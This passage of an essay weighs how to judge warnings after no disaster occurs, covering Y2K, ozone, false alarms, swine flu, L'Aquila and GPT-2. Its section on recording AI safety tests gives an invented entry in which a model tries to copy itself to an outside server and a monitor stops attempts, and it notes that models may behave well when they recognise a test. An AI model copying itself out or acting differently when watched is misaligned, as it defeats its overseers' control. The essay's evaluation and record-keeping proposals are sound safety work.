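Now suppose another country faces the same danger and does nothing, so that a real danger would stay invisible there only 20% of the time. A quiet outcome in that country lowers the probability from 50% to

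(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 17%.

It would take about fifteen cases of a protected country having no disaster to lower the probability this far, because 0.9¹⁵ is roughly 0.2. Anyone judging an old warning should therefore look first at what happened to people who ignored it.

This inference depends on the people in the second country really having been unprotected. If there is an even chance that they had some protection nobody noticed, a real danger would go unseen there 55% of the time, and the absence of a disaster lowers the probability that the danger is real only to 35%. Adding more such countries may help less than expected. Five of them would lower the probability to 5% if each had its own even chance of hidden protection, but only to 23% if the same protection reached either all of them or none.

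### The year-2000 bug

For decades programmers stored years as two digits, so 1965 became 65. This was sensible in the 1960s, when storage was expensive and few people expected their programs to last until 2000. Alan Greenspan, who headed the US central bank, told Congress in 1998 that he had been "one of the culprits". Two-digit years caused errors when a program compared dates in different centuries. Someone born in 1965 would turn 35 in 2000, but the program would calculate their age as 00 − 65 = −65.

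Thomas (2017), who led the consultancy Deloitte's year-2000 work internationally, describes several related faults in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*. Some personal computers would reset their clocks to 1980. Some programmers had used the year 99 to mark the last record in a file, and others had forgotten that 2000 was a leap year. A few errors appeared early. In 1992 a 104-year-old American, Mary Bandar, received an invitation to join a class of four-year-olds because her birth year was recorded as "88".

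The US Commerce Department estimated that Americans spent about $100 billion on the Y2K problem, including about $8.5 billion in federal spending. Worldwide estimates ranged from $200 billion to $600 billion. John Koskinen, who coordinated the work for the White House, favoured the lowest figure and called the early range "pretty much guesses" in an interview, *What Happened to Y2K?* (Office of International Information Programs, 2000).

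### What testers found and what failed

Engineers could test a machine by setting its clock forward. When a Swedish nuclear utility did this in 1998, the computers shut down the reactor. When Chrysler tried it at an assembly plant in 1997, the security system would not let anyone in or out. Visa found that a tenth of its card terminals could not handle cards expiring after 1999. According to Koskinen, Los Angeles County estimated that about 60% of its systems would have stopped.

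Other tests were reassuring. Kraft, the food company, tested 832 industrial controllers. About 83 of them used dates, and about three of those had faults. Engineers spent a year checking lifts and found them safe. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of embedded chips, the small processors built into equipment, to fail. By the end of 1999 they expected 0.001% to fail, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. People had feared blackouts largely because of those chips, but they feared broken payrolls because of business software, where testers kept finding faults.

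In a comment on a sceptical blog post, *The misallocation of scepticism* (John Q, 2006), former auditor Nathan Williams recalled seeing about 10,000 separate date bugs in eight months, mostly from large businesses and financial firms. He said that most of the bugs would not have crashed a computer, and that earlier repairs had introduced many of them. He concluded that they were "noise" compared with the bugs companies already lived with.

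Some systems did fail in January 2000. In the worst failure Thomas reports, a program in nine British hospitals miscalculated pregnant women's dates of birth. More than 150 women received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome, and some at high risk were told they needed no further tests. The Pentagon lost the use of a satellite intelligence system for several hours, which Thomas attributes to a botched year-2000 repair.

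GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review by Congress's auditors, describes a group that is useful here because it had not prepared. By mid-February 2000, 872 senders had submitted at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099 to Medicare, the US health programme for older people. Most came from medical providers who had not upgraded their systems. Their software failed as experts had warned, but Medicare's contractors simply returned the claims.

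At a conference later that January, officials and company managers shared information about the failures. Umpleby (2017) reports in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* that they classed 80% as insignificant, 16% as brief interruptions of service and 4% as significant interruptions. No count was complete, because organisations had no reason to publicise problems they could fix quietly. The Senate committee noticed that 32 countries had officially reported no incidents, though reliable news services had reported many in those countries.

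### The countries and firms that did little

In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) looks at people who ignored the warnings about the year-2000 bug. Italy's official year-2000 body first met in February 1999, and much of Eastern Europe and the developing world did almost nothing. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany around New Year, but both countries had only minor problems, as did small firms that had made no repairs. Quiggin concludes that most of the money spent on preparation was wasted. He argues that, except for a few systems that must never stop, organisations should have waited to see what broke and then repaired it, a policy he calls "fix on failure".

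He also thinks people could have known this by mid-1999. Many organisations had already begun their 2000 financial year, and the consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999. Since no critical system had failed, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero critical failures. That estimate is too confident, because even if there were going to be eight or nine critical failures in total, there was about a 5% chance of seeing none in 1999, with five or six still to come. But the doomsayers expected far more than five or six, so the lack of critical failures in 1999 was good evidence against a general collapse.

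The main reply is that people who did little had help from others. According to The Conversation, people who prepared protected those who didn't, because software companies sent their patches everywhere. Umpleby explains how this may have happened in Italy. When the national coordinator finally contacted the main utilities, they told him, "It's been fixed." Multinational companies had been working with them for some time, and apparently nobody had told the government.

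Late starters also had an easier job. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations set up to help governments share information, reported that automatic tools had cut the cost of repairing a line of business software from $1–2 in 1996 to a few pennies. Late starters also didn't need to test lifts, because others had already done so. Italy had made some preparations too. Figures that Thomas quotes for 1999 work out at spending of $97 per telephone line in Italy and $195 in the United States.

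A case where nobody seems to have taken precautions can be misleading, as an accident at the end of 1996 shows. Control software at an aluminium plant could not handle the 366th day of a leap year, and the resulting shutdown damaged equipment. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its staff heard about the failure in time to override the program by hand. An outsider who saw only the Tasmanian plant would have found unrepaired software and no damage, and might have concluded that the fault was harmless.

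Quiggin has two answers. If the danger lay in huge numbers of devices that each needed checking, late starters could not have borrowed much from others. If they could have, Australia should have waited and borrowed too. The first answer is weak, because the most useful thing to borrow was the knowledge that most devices did not need checking. The second is better, at least for organisations that used standard equipment. A bank with millions of lines of its own code could not have waited for another bank to repair them. According to Koskinen's interview, American federal agencies began coordinated repairs in 1995 and were still working as fast as they could in mid-1999.

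The small firms are stronger evidence for Quiggin's view. The Senate committee's list of failures includes malfunctions at more than 15% of small businesses in France, though the committee could not verify every item. Even if that figure is right, the firms evidently repaired the faults with little trouble. Waiting worked for them, partly because larger customers had already made suppliers write the patches.

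Before 2000, almost nobody deliberately left machines unrepaired to see what would happen. *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?*, a magazine explainer from the time, says that one American state did so with three computers, and that all three shut down when the year changed. It doesn't name the state, and three computers cannot show whether a power grid would have failed. A few hundred organisations could each have left one unimportant machine unrepaired and published the result. That would have settled much of the argument at very little cost.

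### How much of the money was well spent

The American reviews do not measure how much damage the spending prevented. The Senate committee judged the spending necessary because testimony in 1998 and early 1999 had convinced it that the threat was real. That was a good reason to spend the money, but it isn't evidence of what the money achieved. GAO reports that the share of critical federal systems ready for 2000 rose from 21% in May 1997 to 99.9% in December 1999, so the agencies clearly did the work. But the committee and GAO had both spent years urging the agencies to do it, which made them poor judges of whether it was excessive.

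There was little chance of a better review later, because the committee disbanded on the day it published its report, 29 February 2000, and the international centre planned to close the next day. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, but Quiggin found that the government's 17-page final account did not compare costs and benefits. He explains that few managers had objected to the expense because anyone who argued for waiting would take the blame if a system failed, while nobody was likely to be blamed for spending too much. Koskinen, who thought the money was well spent, likewise said in his interview that no company head could excuse a failure by pointing to the savings.

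In 2009 Slate quoted Leon Kappelman, a professor who had worked on several technical committees, as estimating that 80–90% of the money was well spent. Nobody can say whether his figure or Quiggin's "most" is accurate, because neither is based on accounts that divide the spending by purpose.

The evidence supports some kinds of work better than others. It is strong for repairs to the large systems that ran payrolls, benefits and bank accounts, because testers found many faults there and nobody could have fixed them all in a few days. It also supports the early search for faulty chips, since nobody knew then how rare they were, but there was little reason to continue after the estimated share of faulty chips fell to 0.001%. The evidence is weak for work at most small firms, and it doesn't support replacing equipment that had never contained a clock. Thomas says some suppliers refused to certify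 such equipment so that they could sell new models.

Part of the money also bought computers that organisations would soon have needed anyway. Koskinen thought federal agencies had replaced old systems in 20–25% of cases. If an agency buys a $10 million system two years early and could otherwise have earned 5% a year on the money, the bug cost it about $0.9 million. Only that amount, not the full $10 million, should be counted as wasted or well spent on the bug.

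### Ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would thin the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they drift up into the stratosphere. There ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, which attack ozone:

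Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

The US National Academy of Sciences repeatedly estimated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if companies kept releasing CFCs at about the then-current rate.

| Year of report | Eventual loss of ozone |
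|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7% |
| 1979 | About 16% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

The estimate more than doubled at first, largely because chemists measured a reaction between two other trace gases and found it much faster than they had assumed. It then fell as chemists corrected more reaction rates and modellers allowed for other gases that people were adding to the air. In 1984 a critic could fairly have said that the predicted danger had shrunk by four-fifths in five years.

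In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". The modellers had considered only reactions between gases, but in the polar winter chlorine also reacts on the surfaces of cloud particles, which turns it into forms that destroy ozone quickly once the sun returns. The warning had been right about the cause of the damage but badly wrong about where and when it would appear.

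Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the hole. The treaty required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and later amendments required them to stop almost entirely by 1996. On the day of the signing, a NASA research aircraft flew from Chile into the hole and measured chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the equations above. Ozone dropped sharply where the concentration of chlorine monoxide jumped.

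### The world without the treaty

In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated what would have happened to the atmosphere if production of CFCs and similar chemicals had kept growing by 3% a year. In the simulation, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065, and the summer sun in a city such as Washington could burn skin in about five minutes.

At that rate, production in 2065 would be ten times as large as in 1987. People would surely have acted long before then. Like the epidemic projections that assumed no reaction, the calculation therefore doesn't show what would probably have happened if the Montreal negotiations had failed. In a more modest calculation in 2015, Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues found that without the treaty the Antarctic ozone hole would have been about 40% larger by 2013, and that a deep hole would have opened over the Arctic in 2011.

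This counterfactual is still much stronger than any for the year-2000 bug. Chemists have measured the reactions in laboratories, and instruments on aircraft have detected the expected chlorine compounds where ozone disappears. Monitoring stations have tracked CFCs in the air for decades. The 2022 edition of the UN's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* reports that chlorine in the lower atmosphere has fallen by more than a tenth since its peak in 1993. Over most of the world, ozone stopped declining in the late 1990s, soon after chlorine peaked. The assessment projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if countries keep to the treaty.

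We can judge the ozone warning by more than the lack of a disaster. The ozone layer received part of the predicted chlorine and suffered part of the predicted damage, and the damage stopped growing when the chlorine level did. That would be very hard to explain if chlorine were harmless. We can't make the same comparison for the year-2000 bug, because nobody measured how much faulty software remained at any point.

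Scientists can check whether countries are keeping to the treaty by measuring gases in the air, without relying on governments' reports. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues found that CFC-11, one of the banned gases, had been disappearing from the air more slowly since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Researchers using stations in South Korea and Japan traced much of the extra CFC-11 to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. By contrast, anyone who wanted to know in 1999 whether Italy's power stations had been repaired had to ask the people who ran them.

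More CFCs would almost certainly have destroyed much more ozone. The estimate that two-thirds of it would have been gone by 2065 is less certain, because it depends on the model and the assumed growth in CFCs. Modellers failed to predict the ozone hole, and they could be wrong about 2065 too.

### The preparedness paradox

Three polls show how Americans' view of the year-2000 bug changed. On 28 December 1999, 59% called the warnings necessary precautions and 38% called them overreactions, according to Gallup's *Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate*. In CBS News' *Poll* of 2 January 2000, 63% credited the lack of problems to the time and effort spent on repairs, and 32% thought the problems had never been serious. When YouGov asked people aged 30 and over in January 2024, 68% chose "an exaggerated problem that wasted time and resources" and 14% chose a serious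 problem managed effectively.

These polls are weak evidence of the preparedness paradox, because they asked different questions and many of the people YouGov asked had been children in 1999. Some people may also have had good reason to doubt the danger. Gallup found that 70% of Americans expected major problems abroad, while 37% expected them at home. They sensibly thought that less prepared countries would suffer more, but those countries were fine. Concluding that a danger was small is a mistake only if the evidence shows it was large, and the evidence doesn't show that for power grids in 2000.

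The mistake can still do harm. Thomas complains that people now cite the year-2000 bug as a reason to ignore experts on climate change. They are dismissing a danger that scientists can measure because of a case in which nobody measured what would have happened without the repairs.

The closest experiments tested how people respond when luck, rather than preparation, spares them. Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin reported in 2011 that people who read about earlier hurricanes that had happened to spare their home were less willing to protect themselves from the next one. In further experiments, the effect weakened or reversed when people read vivid details of how close the earlier storm had come to doing damage. So people seem to treat an escape as evidence of safety, and reminding them of the near miss may help. These studies used imagined storms, and they don't show how people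 reason after a precaution has saved them.

Evidence from elections suggests that politicians gain little from preventing disasters. In 2009 the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Yet the two estimated that a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. Voters may underrate the danger or not notice the spending. The result is consistent with the paradox but does not prove that the paradox explains how people voted.

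### What to record about AI

Suppose the next ten years pass without an AI catastrophe. In 2036 some people will say that safeguards prevented one, and others will say that the danger was imaginary. Their argument could be as inconclusive as the one about the year-2000 bug. If a real danger had a 90% chance of causing no catastrophe with those safeguards in place, someone who began by thinking the danger was 50% likely to be real would end up thinking it was 47% likely.

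Results from tests without safeguards could change that. Suppose that during the decade developers run contained tests with the safeguards off. If the danger is real, they have an 80% chance of finding clearly dangerous behaviour. If it isn't, they still have a 10% chance, because an artificial test can provoke behaviour that would never matter in ordinary use. If they find it, the same quiet decade leaves the probability at

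(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 88%.

If they don't, the probability should be

(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 17%.

The second result is as informative as a decade without protection in which no disaster occurred, and getting it doesn't require leaving the public unprotected. But this holds only if developers also publish the tests that find no problem. Kraft's result is informative because the company counted all 832 controllers. A list of only the three faulty ones would have suggested a much larger danger.

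A useful entry for one test might read as follows. All the details are invented.

> We tested the model from 8 to 19 March 2027, before release. In 500 contained runs without safeguards, it tried to copy itself to an outside server 6 times and succeeded twice. In 500 runs with safeguards, it tried 5 times, and the monitor stopped every attempt. When we retrained the model and repeated the first test, it made no attempts in 500 runs. On 2 April we sent the method and the repair to four other developers. An outside evaluator holds the logs.

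A reader can see from these figures that stopping five out of five attempts is weak evidence that the monitor works. A monitor that missed 45% of attempts would still have a 5% chance of doing this. It would have to stop 29 attempts in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than one in ten. The evidence for the repair is stronger, but after 500 clean runs the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, half the original rate. A model might also behave well because it recognises a test, so the evaluator should record any sign of this.

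In 2036, people will look for companies and countries that took few precautions and came to no harm. They will be especially interested in models whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards. Before counting these as unprotected cases, they will need to know what training methods, fixes and warnings the developers had received from others, and whether the models were capable enough to do serious damage. Governments could collect this information each year, since it will be hard to reconstruct later.

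Developers can also estimate how many faults they have missed by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 40 faults, the other finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If its 30 faults are also 30% of all faults, there are about 100 in total. Together the teams have found 58, so about 42 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy faults, which makes the search look more thorough than it was. If a company records only the 58 faults and their repairs, later readers can't tell whether years without a disaster were due to good testing or harmless faults.

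Laws on incident reporting will not produce most of these records. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, for example, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it largely excludes behaviour that developers deliberately provoke in tests. Governments would need a separate register for faults that developers catch before release and attempts that monitors stop after release. They should also ask companies to break down their safety spending by purpose, so that nobody has to guess in 2036 how much of it was useful.

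Someone who warns of a catastrophe should also write down now how likely a decade without one would be if the danger is real, both with the expected safeguards and without them. If she thinks a real danger has a 95% chance of staying hidden until 2036 whatever anyone does, a quiet decade is hardly evidence against her warning, and people should know that before the decade begins. A sceptic should write down which test results would worry him.

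Finally, someone has to keep the records, because a developer that wants looser rules may benefit from discarding evidence of danger, as may a safety agency that wants a larger budget from discarding evidence that a precaution was unnecessary. Governments could give copies to an auditor independent of both and fund a 2036 review in advance. Some entries will contain details that could help an attacker, and the auditor can withhold those details for a fixed number of years while publishing the counts.

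## How to weigh false alarms against missed disasters

Asteroid astronomers expect to withdraw nearly all the warnings they send to governments. Whether a forecaster should accept so many false alarms depends on how much harm each one does and how much people would lose if disaster came without warning.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L, which will otherwise happen with probability p. Anyone who takes the precaution pays C for certain. Anyone who doesn't take it loses pL on average. The precaution is therefore worth taking if

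p > C/L.

If a town can put up flood barriers for €1 million and a flood would do €50 million of damage, the threshold for acting is 2%. Suppose the town's hydrologist warns of a 5% chance of flooding in each of 100 springs. Responding every time would cost €100 million. Ignoring her would lead to five floods on average, costing €250 million. The town should respond every time, although about 95 of the warnings will be false alarms.

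*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, and a wolf would eat three sheep worth $200 each, the boy should call for help whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 60/600 = 10%. The villagers should therefore accept about nine false alarms for every real wolf, but they stopped coming after two or three. The calculation doesn't cover lying, which is what Aesop's boy did. Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, similarly argues on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, that if losing the flock is a hundred times worse than a wasted trip, up to 99 false alarms are worth it.

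### What the rule leaves out

The simple rule assumes that the precaution prevents all the damage. If the barriers stop only 40% of it, the town should compare their cost with 40% of the loss, and the threshold rises from 2% to 5%. C also has to include any harm the precaution does, such as a vaccine's side effects. A precaution can pass the test and still be unfair, because the people who pay for it are often not the people it protects.

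For many catastrophes nobody knows p, but the rule can still help because people only need to agree on whether p is above or below the threshold. Two experts who put a risk at 5% and 20% can both support a precaution with a threshold of 2%. They need to settle their disagreement only if the threshold lies between their estimates. The rule is much less useful when L is human extinction. If the loss is treated as almost unlimited, C/L is close to zero, and any imaginable danger seems to justify any expense, even on precautions that carry some small risk of catastrophe themselves.

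The rule also treats each warning as if it were the only one. Suppose each false alarm has a further cost T, because fewer people heed later warnings. A warning is then worth issuing if

pL > C + (1 − p)T.

With C = 1, L = 50 and p = 5%, this holds as long as T is below about 1.6. The hydrologist should therefore warn of a 5% risk unless the harm from lost trust would be more than about 1.6 times the cost of the precaution.

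Roulston and Smith show how much the loss of trust from false alarms could change the best threshold for issuing a warning. In their simplest model, the share of people who obey a warning equals the threshold, so if forecasters warn whenever the probability is above 30%, only 30% of people respond. They also assume that all forecast probabilities are equally common and that the precaution costs almost nothing. The damage that warnings prevent is then proportional to t(1 − t²), where t is the threshold, and is largest at t = 1/√3, or about 58%. Without the loss of trust, the best threshold would be close to zero. At the time, Britain's Met Office was using 60% for its early warnings of severe weather.

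That result depends on an invented link between false alarms and how often people obey warnings. When Roulston and Smith varied the link, a higher threshold for issuing warnings sometimes cut total costs by more than half. It saved less than 5% when the event was rare and the public was very impatient with false alarms, because people then ignored nearly every warning anyway. Roulston and Smith admitted that the real link was poorly understood.

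### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so tornadoes are a good case for studying the effects of false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm ratio was associated with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries.

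Casualty counts do not show whether people took shelter. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed people within a month of a tornado warning in their county. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves, but they did not seem to know that false alarms were more common there. Almost 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area as 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most areas more than half of warnings were false alarms. The actual proportion of false alarms did not predict people's ratings after controlling for other factors.

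Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no evidence that false alarms made people less likely to act on warnings. They surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern states, who guessed on average that 39% of local warnings were false, when the actual average was about 87%. The actual share of false warnings in an area did not predict whether people there said they had taken action, and those who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had.

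Surveys like these can't easily separate the effect of false alarms from everything else that differs between counties. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn avoided this problem by running an experiment, which LeClerc describes in full in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014). Students played the manager of a road-maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 and failing to salt on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was above 20%. A computer advised most of the students when to salt, using a different threshold for each group. Half of those who received advice also saw the probability of freezing. LeClerc analysed the results of 354 students.

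| Computer advises salting at | Share of advice that was a false alarm | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Expected cost per night, advice only | Expected cost per night, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

Students followed the advice less in the first and last groups than in the middle two. The first group had seen too many false alarms and the last, LeClerc suggests, too many missed freezes. The first group's higher costs are weaker evidence of lost trust than they seem, because following its advice exactly would have cost $42 a night more than following the 20% advice. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, concluded that slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference, whereas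 adding the probability improved both decisions and compliance.

A larger experiment found that false alarms had a small but lasting effect. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) reports that 2,000 people in Britain were given 500 points in each of ten imaginary seasons and asked how much they would pay for protection against extreme weather. People who received a warning after nine seasons of accurate forecasts offered 330 points on average, compared with 305 for those whose forecasts had been prone to false alarms. False alarms in the first three seasons had about as much effect as recent ones.

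### Why the studies disagree

Part of the answer is statistical. Almost a third of the people in Lim and colleagues' surveys lived in counties where every recent warning had been false, and most of the rest lived in counties with false-alarm rates nearly as high. The difference between 80% and 100% may be too small to reveal any effect of false alarms. The rates in LeClerc's groups ranged only from 53% to 68%. Simmons and Sutter compared places across the whole country over almost two decades, but places with many false alarms may also have weaker houses or tornadoes that are harder to predict, and no set of controls is certain to account for all such differences.

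The studies also mix different kinds of false alarm. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues created theirs by showing people a 60–85% chance of extreme weather when the true chance was often only 15–40%. Their participants were right to trust those forecasts less. LeClerc's computer used sound probabilities and only set the threshold for advice too low or too high. A calibrated 5% warning also rests on a sound probability, so when nothing happens, someone who knows that it means 5% has almost no reason to trust the forecaster less.

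A false alarm does more harm when there was no danger at all. In Carnation, Washington, a town below a dam, the evacuation siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake. The mayor told Nautilus that he drives to the evacuation site each time and waits for residents who don't come.

False alarms therefore do some harm by reducing trust, but for honest warnings the harm is probably small. Suppose each false alarm leads one person in a hundred to ignore the next ten warnings. If those are also 5% warnings, each is worth 0.05 × 50 − 1 = 1.5 to the people who heed it, so T is 10 × 0.01 × 1.5 = 0.15, far below the limit of 1.6. If the next ten are 50% warnings, each is worth 24 and T rises to 2.4, above the limit. A forecaster who issues many low-probability warnings should therefore print the probability on each one, so that people don't confuse them with urgent warnings.

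Explaining a false alarm afterwards may help too. In June 2026 hundreds of people in Wellington, New Zealand, left their homes because of forecast swells that did little damage, and some residents called the warning an overreaction. Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026), in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems*, point out that the swells did arrive, with one buoy recording a wave of about 10 metres. They propose that officials publish a review after every such event and that communities help set the thresholds for warnings. They report that people generally keep responding to warnings as long as they understand the basis for them.

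### Swine flu, 1976

In February 1976 laboratories identified a new influenza virus in army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. It was similar to the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, and tests showed that it had spread to more than 200 recruits. David Sencer, who directed the Center for Disease Control, and Donald Millar, who ran the vaccination programme, describe what followed in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). On 13 March Sencer recommended vaccinating the whole country. He argued in a memo that the government could tolerate "unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Ford announced the programme later that month, with a budget of $137 million.

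Vaccination began in October and reached about 45 million people in ten weeks, though swine flu never spread beyond Fort Dix. Doctors then began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause paralysis, in vaccinated people. The government stopped the programme on 16 December. Lawrence Schonberger and colleagues later counted 532 people who developed the syndrome soon after vaccination, and estimated that the vaccine had caused slightly less than one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or around 400 in all.

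Was this a bad decision, or a good one with an unlucky result? Suppose a pandemic would have killed one American in 2,000, the vaccine would have prevented 70% of those deaths, and a case of the syndrome is a tenth as bad as a death. Counting only the side effect, the threshold for vaccinating someone is

(0.1 × 1/100,000) / (0.7 × 1/2,000) = 0.3%.

Most of the experts thought a pandemic was unlikely, but few would have put the probability that low. Given these figures, Sencer was right to prefer vaccination to doing nothing.

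Sencer had a third option, which was to make the vaccine but delay the injections. Manufacturing had to start soon because the drug companies were about to slaughter the roosters they needed to produce fertilised eggs for the vaccine. One member of his advisory committee suggested stockpiling. Another, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would make them change course, but the committee never answered him.

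Neustadt and Fineberg consider that unanswered question central in *The Swine Flu Affair*, their 1978 study for the health secretary. In the chapter *Reflections*, they complain that Sencer had combined the two decisions into one with a two-week deadline. He wrote in his memo that there was a strong possibility of a pandemic, and he and the assistant health secretary were proud of refusing to give the president a number. By July Ford had no grounds for changing his mind, because nobody had told him in March what would count as grounds. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that Sencer could have set an automatic trigger for mass vaccination, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

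Sencer and Millar reply that flu could have spread faster than health workers could vaccinate. Officials in some sceptical states told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have done the job within two months of a new outbreak, which might have been too slow in midwinter. But the case for waiting grew stronger every month. Suppose the chance of a pandemic was 10% in March, and that a real one would have shown itself by mid-December nine times out of ten. With no new outbreak, the chance had fallen to

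(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1) = 1.1%.

That is still above 0.3%, so vaccination would have been worthwhile if December had been the last opportunity. But the vaccine was already in storage, and a trigger could have released it later.

### L'Aquila, 2009

Italian officials made the opposite error. Small earthquakes had shaken the city of L'Aquila for months when a local technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, began predicting a large one from measurements of radon gas. Seismologists had no good reason to trust his method, and one of his alarms, for the nearby town of Sulmona, proved false. The head of Italy's civil protection agency, Guido Bertolaso, called a meeting of experts in L'Aquila for 31 March. In a phone call that investigators tapped, he described the meeting as a media operation to calm people down.

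Before the meeting his deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television reporter that the situation was favourable because the small tremors were releasing energy. He agreed when the reporter suggested that people should relax with a glass of wine. His claim about energy was wrong, because small earthquakes release far too little to prevent a large one, and a swarm of them slightly raises the short-term chance of one. Six days later, at 3:32 a.m., a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people.

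Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers with manslaughter. More than 5,000 scientists signed a letter protesting that nobody can predict earthquakes. The prosecutors answered that they were not accusing anyone of failing to predict one, but of assessing the risk superficially and giving reassurance that persuaded people to stay indoors. Relatives testified that their families had traditionally gone outside after a strong tremor but stayed in bed that night because of the reassurance. In October 2012 a judge convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison.

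An appeal court acquitted the six experts in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. The judges found that the experts had said nothing that contradicted the science of the time, and that the dangerous reassurance had come from De Bernardinis. Italy's highest court upheld the ruling a year later. The acquittals seem right, because a scientist should not go to prison for an official's bad summary. But the relatives fairly complained that none of the experts corrected him in public, although they had five days to do so.

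The cost-loss rule helps explain what the experts should have said. In 2010 the seismologists van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi calculated that the probability of an earthquake had been too low to justify the cost of evacuating the whole city, and concluded that precautions should focus on the weakest buildings. A family in an old stone house faced a higher risk than its neighbours and could spend a night in the car at almost no cost. The same probability of an earthquake could therefore justify that family leaving its house without justifying an evacuation of the city. Roulston and Smith warn that a forecaster who says only "danger" or "no danger" has implicitly chosen one threshold for everyone. In trying to prevent a panic over Giuliani's false alarms, De Bernardinis talked people out of a precaution they were already taking.

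### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a system that wrote passable paragraphs on almost any subject, and published only a small version of it. The company said people might use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. Newspapers reported that it was too dangerous to release. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

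Many researchers thought that OpenAI was seeking publicity, and people still cite GPT-2 as the time AI developers cried wolf. Grace writes that several people have asked her whether people worried about AI safety cried wolf over an earlier GPT model. She knows of no one who did, but she regrets rushing to say so, because in denying it she accepted that a single unfulfilled warning would be shameful.

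"Crying wolf" is a mostly unfair description of OpenAI's conduct. The company described possible misuse, not an approaching catastrophe, and admitted it was unsure that withholding the model was right. It also promised to discuss the policy again within six months, whereas the swine flu programme had no review date. The precaution placed little burden on outside researchers, who had to wait nine months for a model they could partly study in the meantime. But it also gave little protection, because in August two graduates of Brown University released their own copy, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

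The warning about GPT-2 itself was still close to a false alarm. Anyone could use the full model after November 2019, so the quiet years that followed suggest that it could do little harm even when OpenAI wasn't withholding it. OpenAI was right about the kind of misuse but several years early. By 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had found more than 1,000 sites filled with AI-generated news, made with much better models. The fairest criticism is that OpenAI gave no probability. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, from 2022, villagers call a boy an alarmist because his 5% warnings don't come true. The villagers knew how likely the boy thought a wolf was, but newspaper readers in 2019 could not tell whether OpenAI thought serious misuse was likely or barely possible.

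### The break-in at Hugging Face

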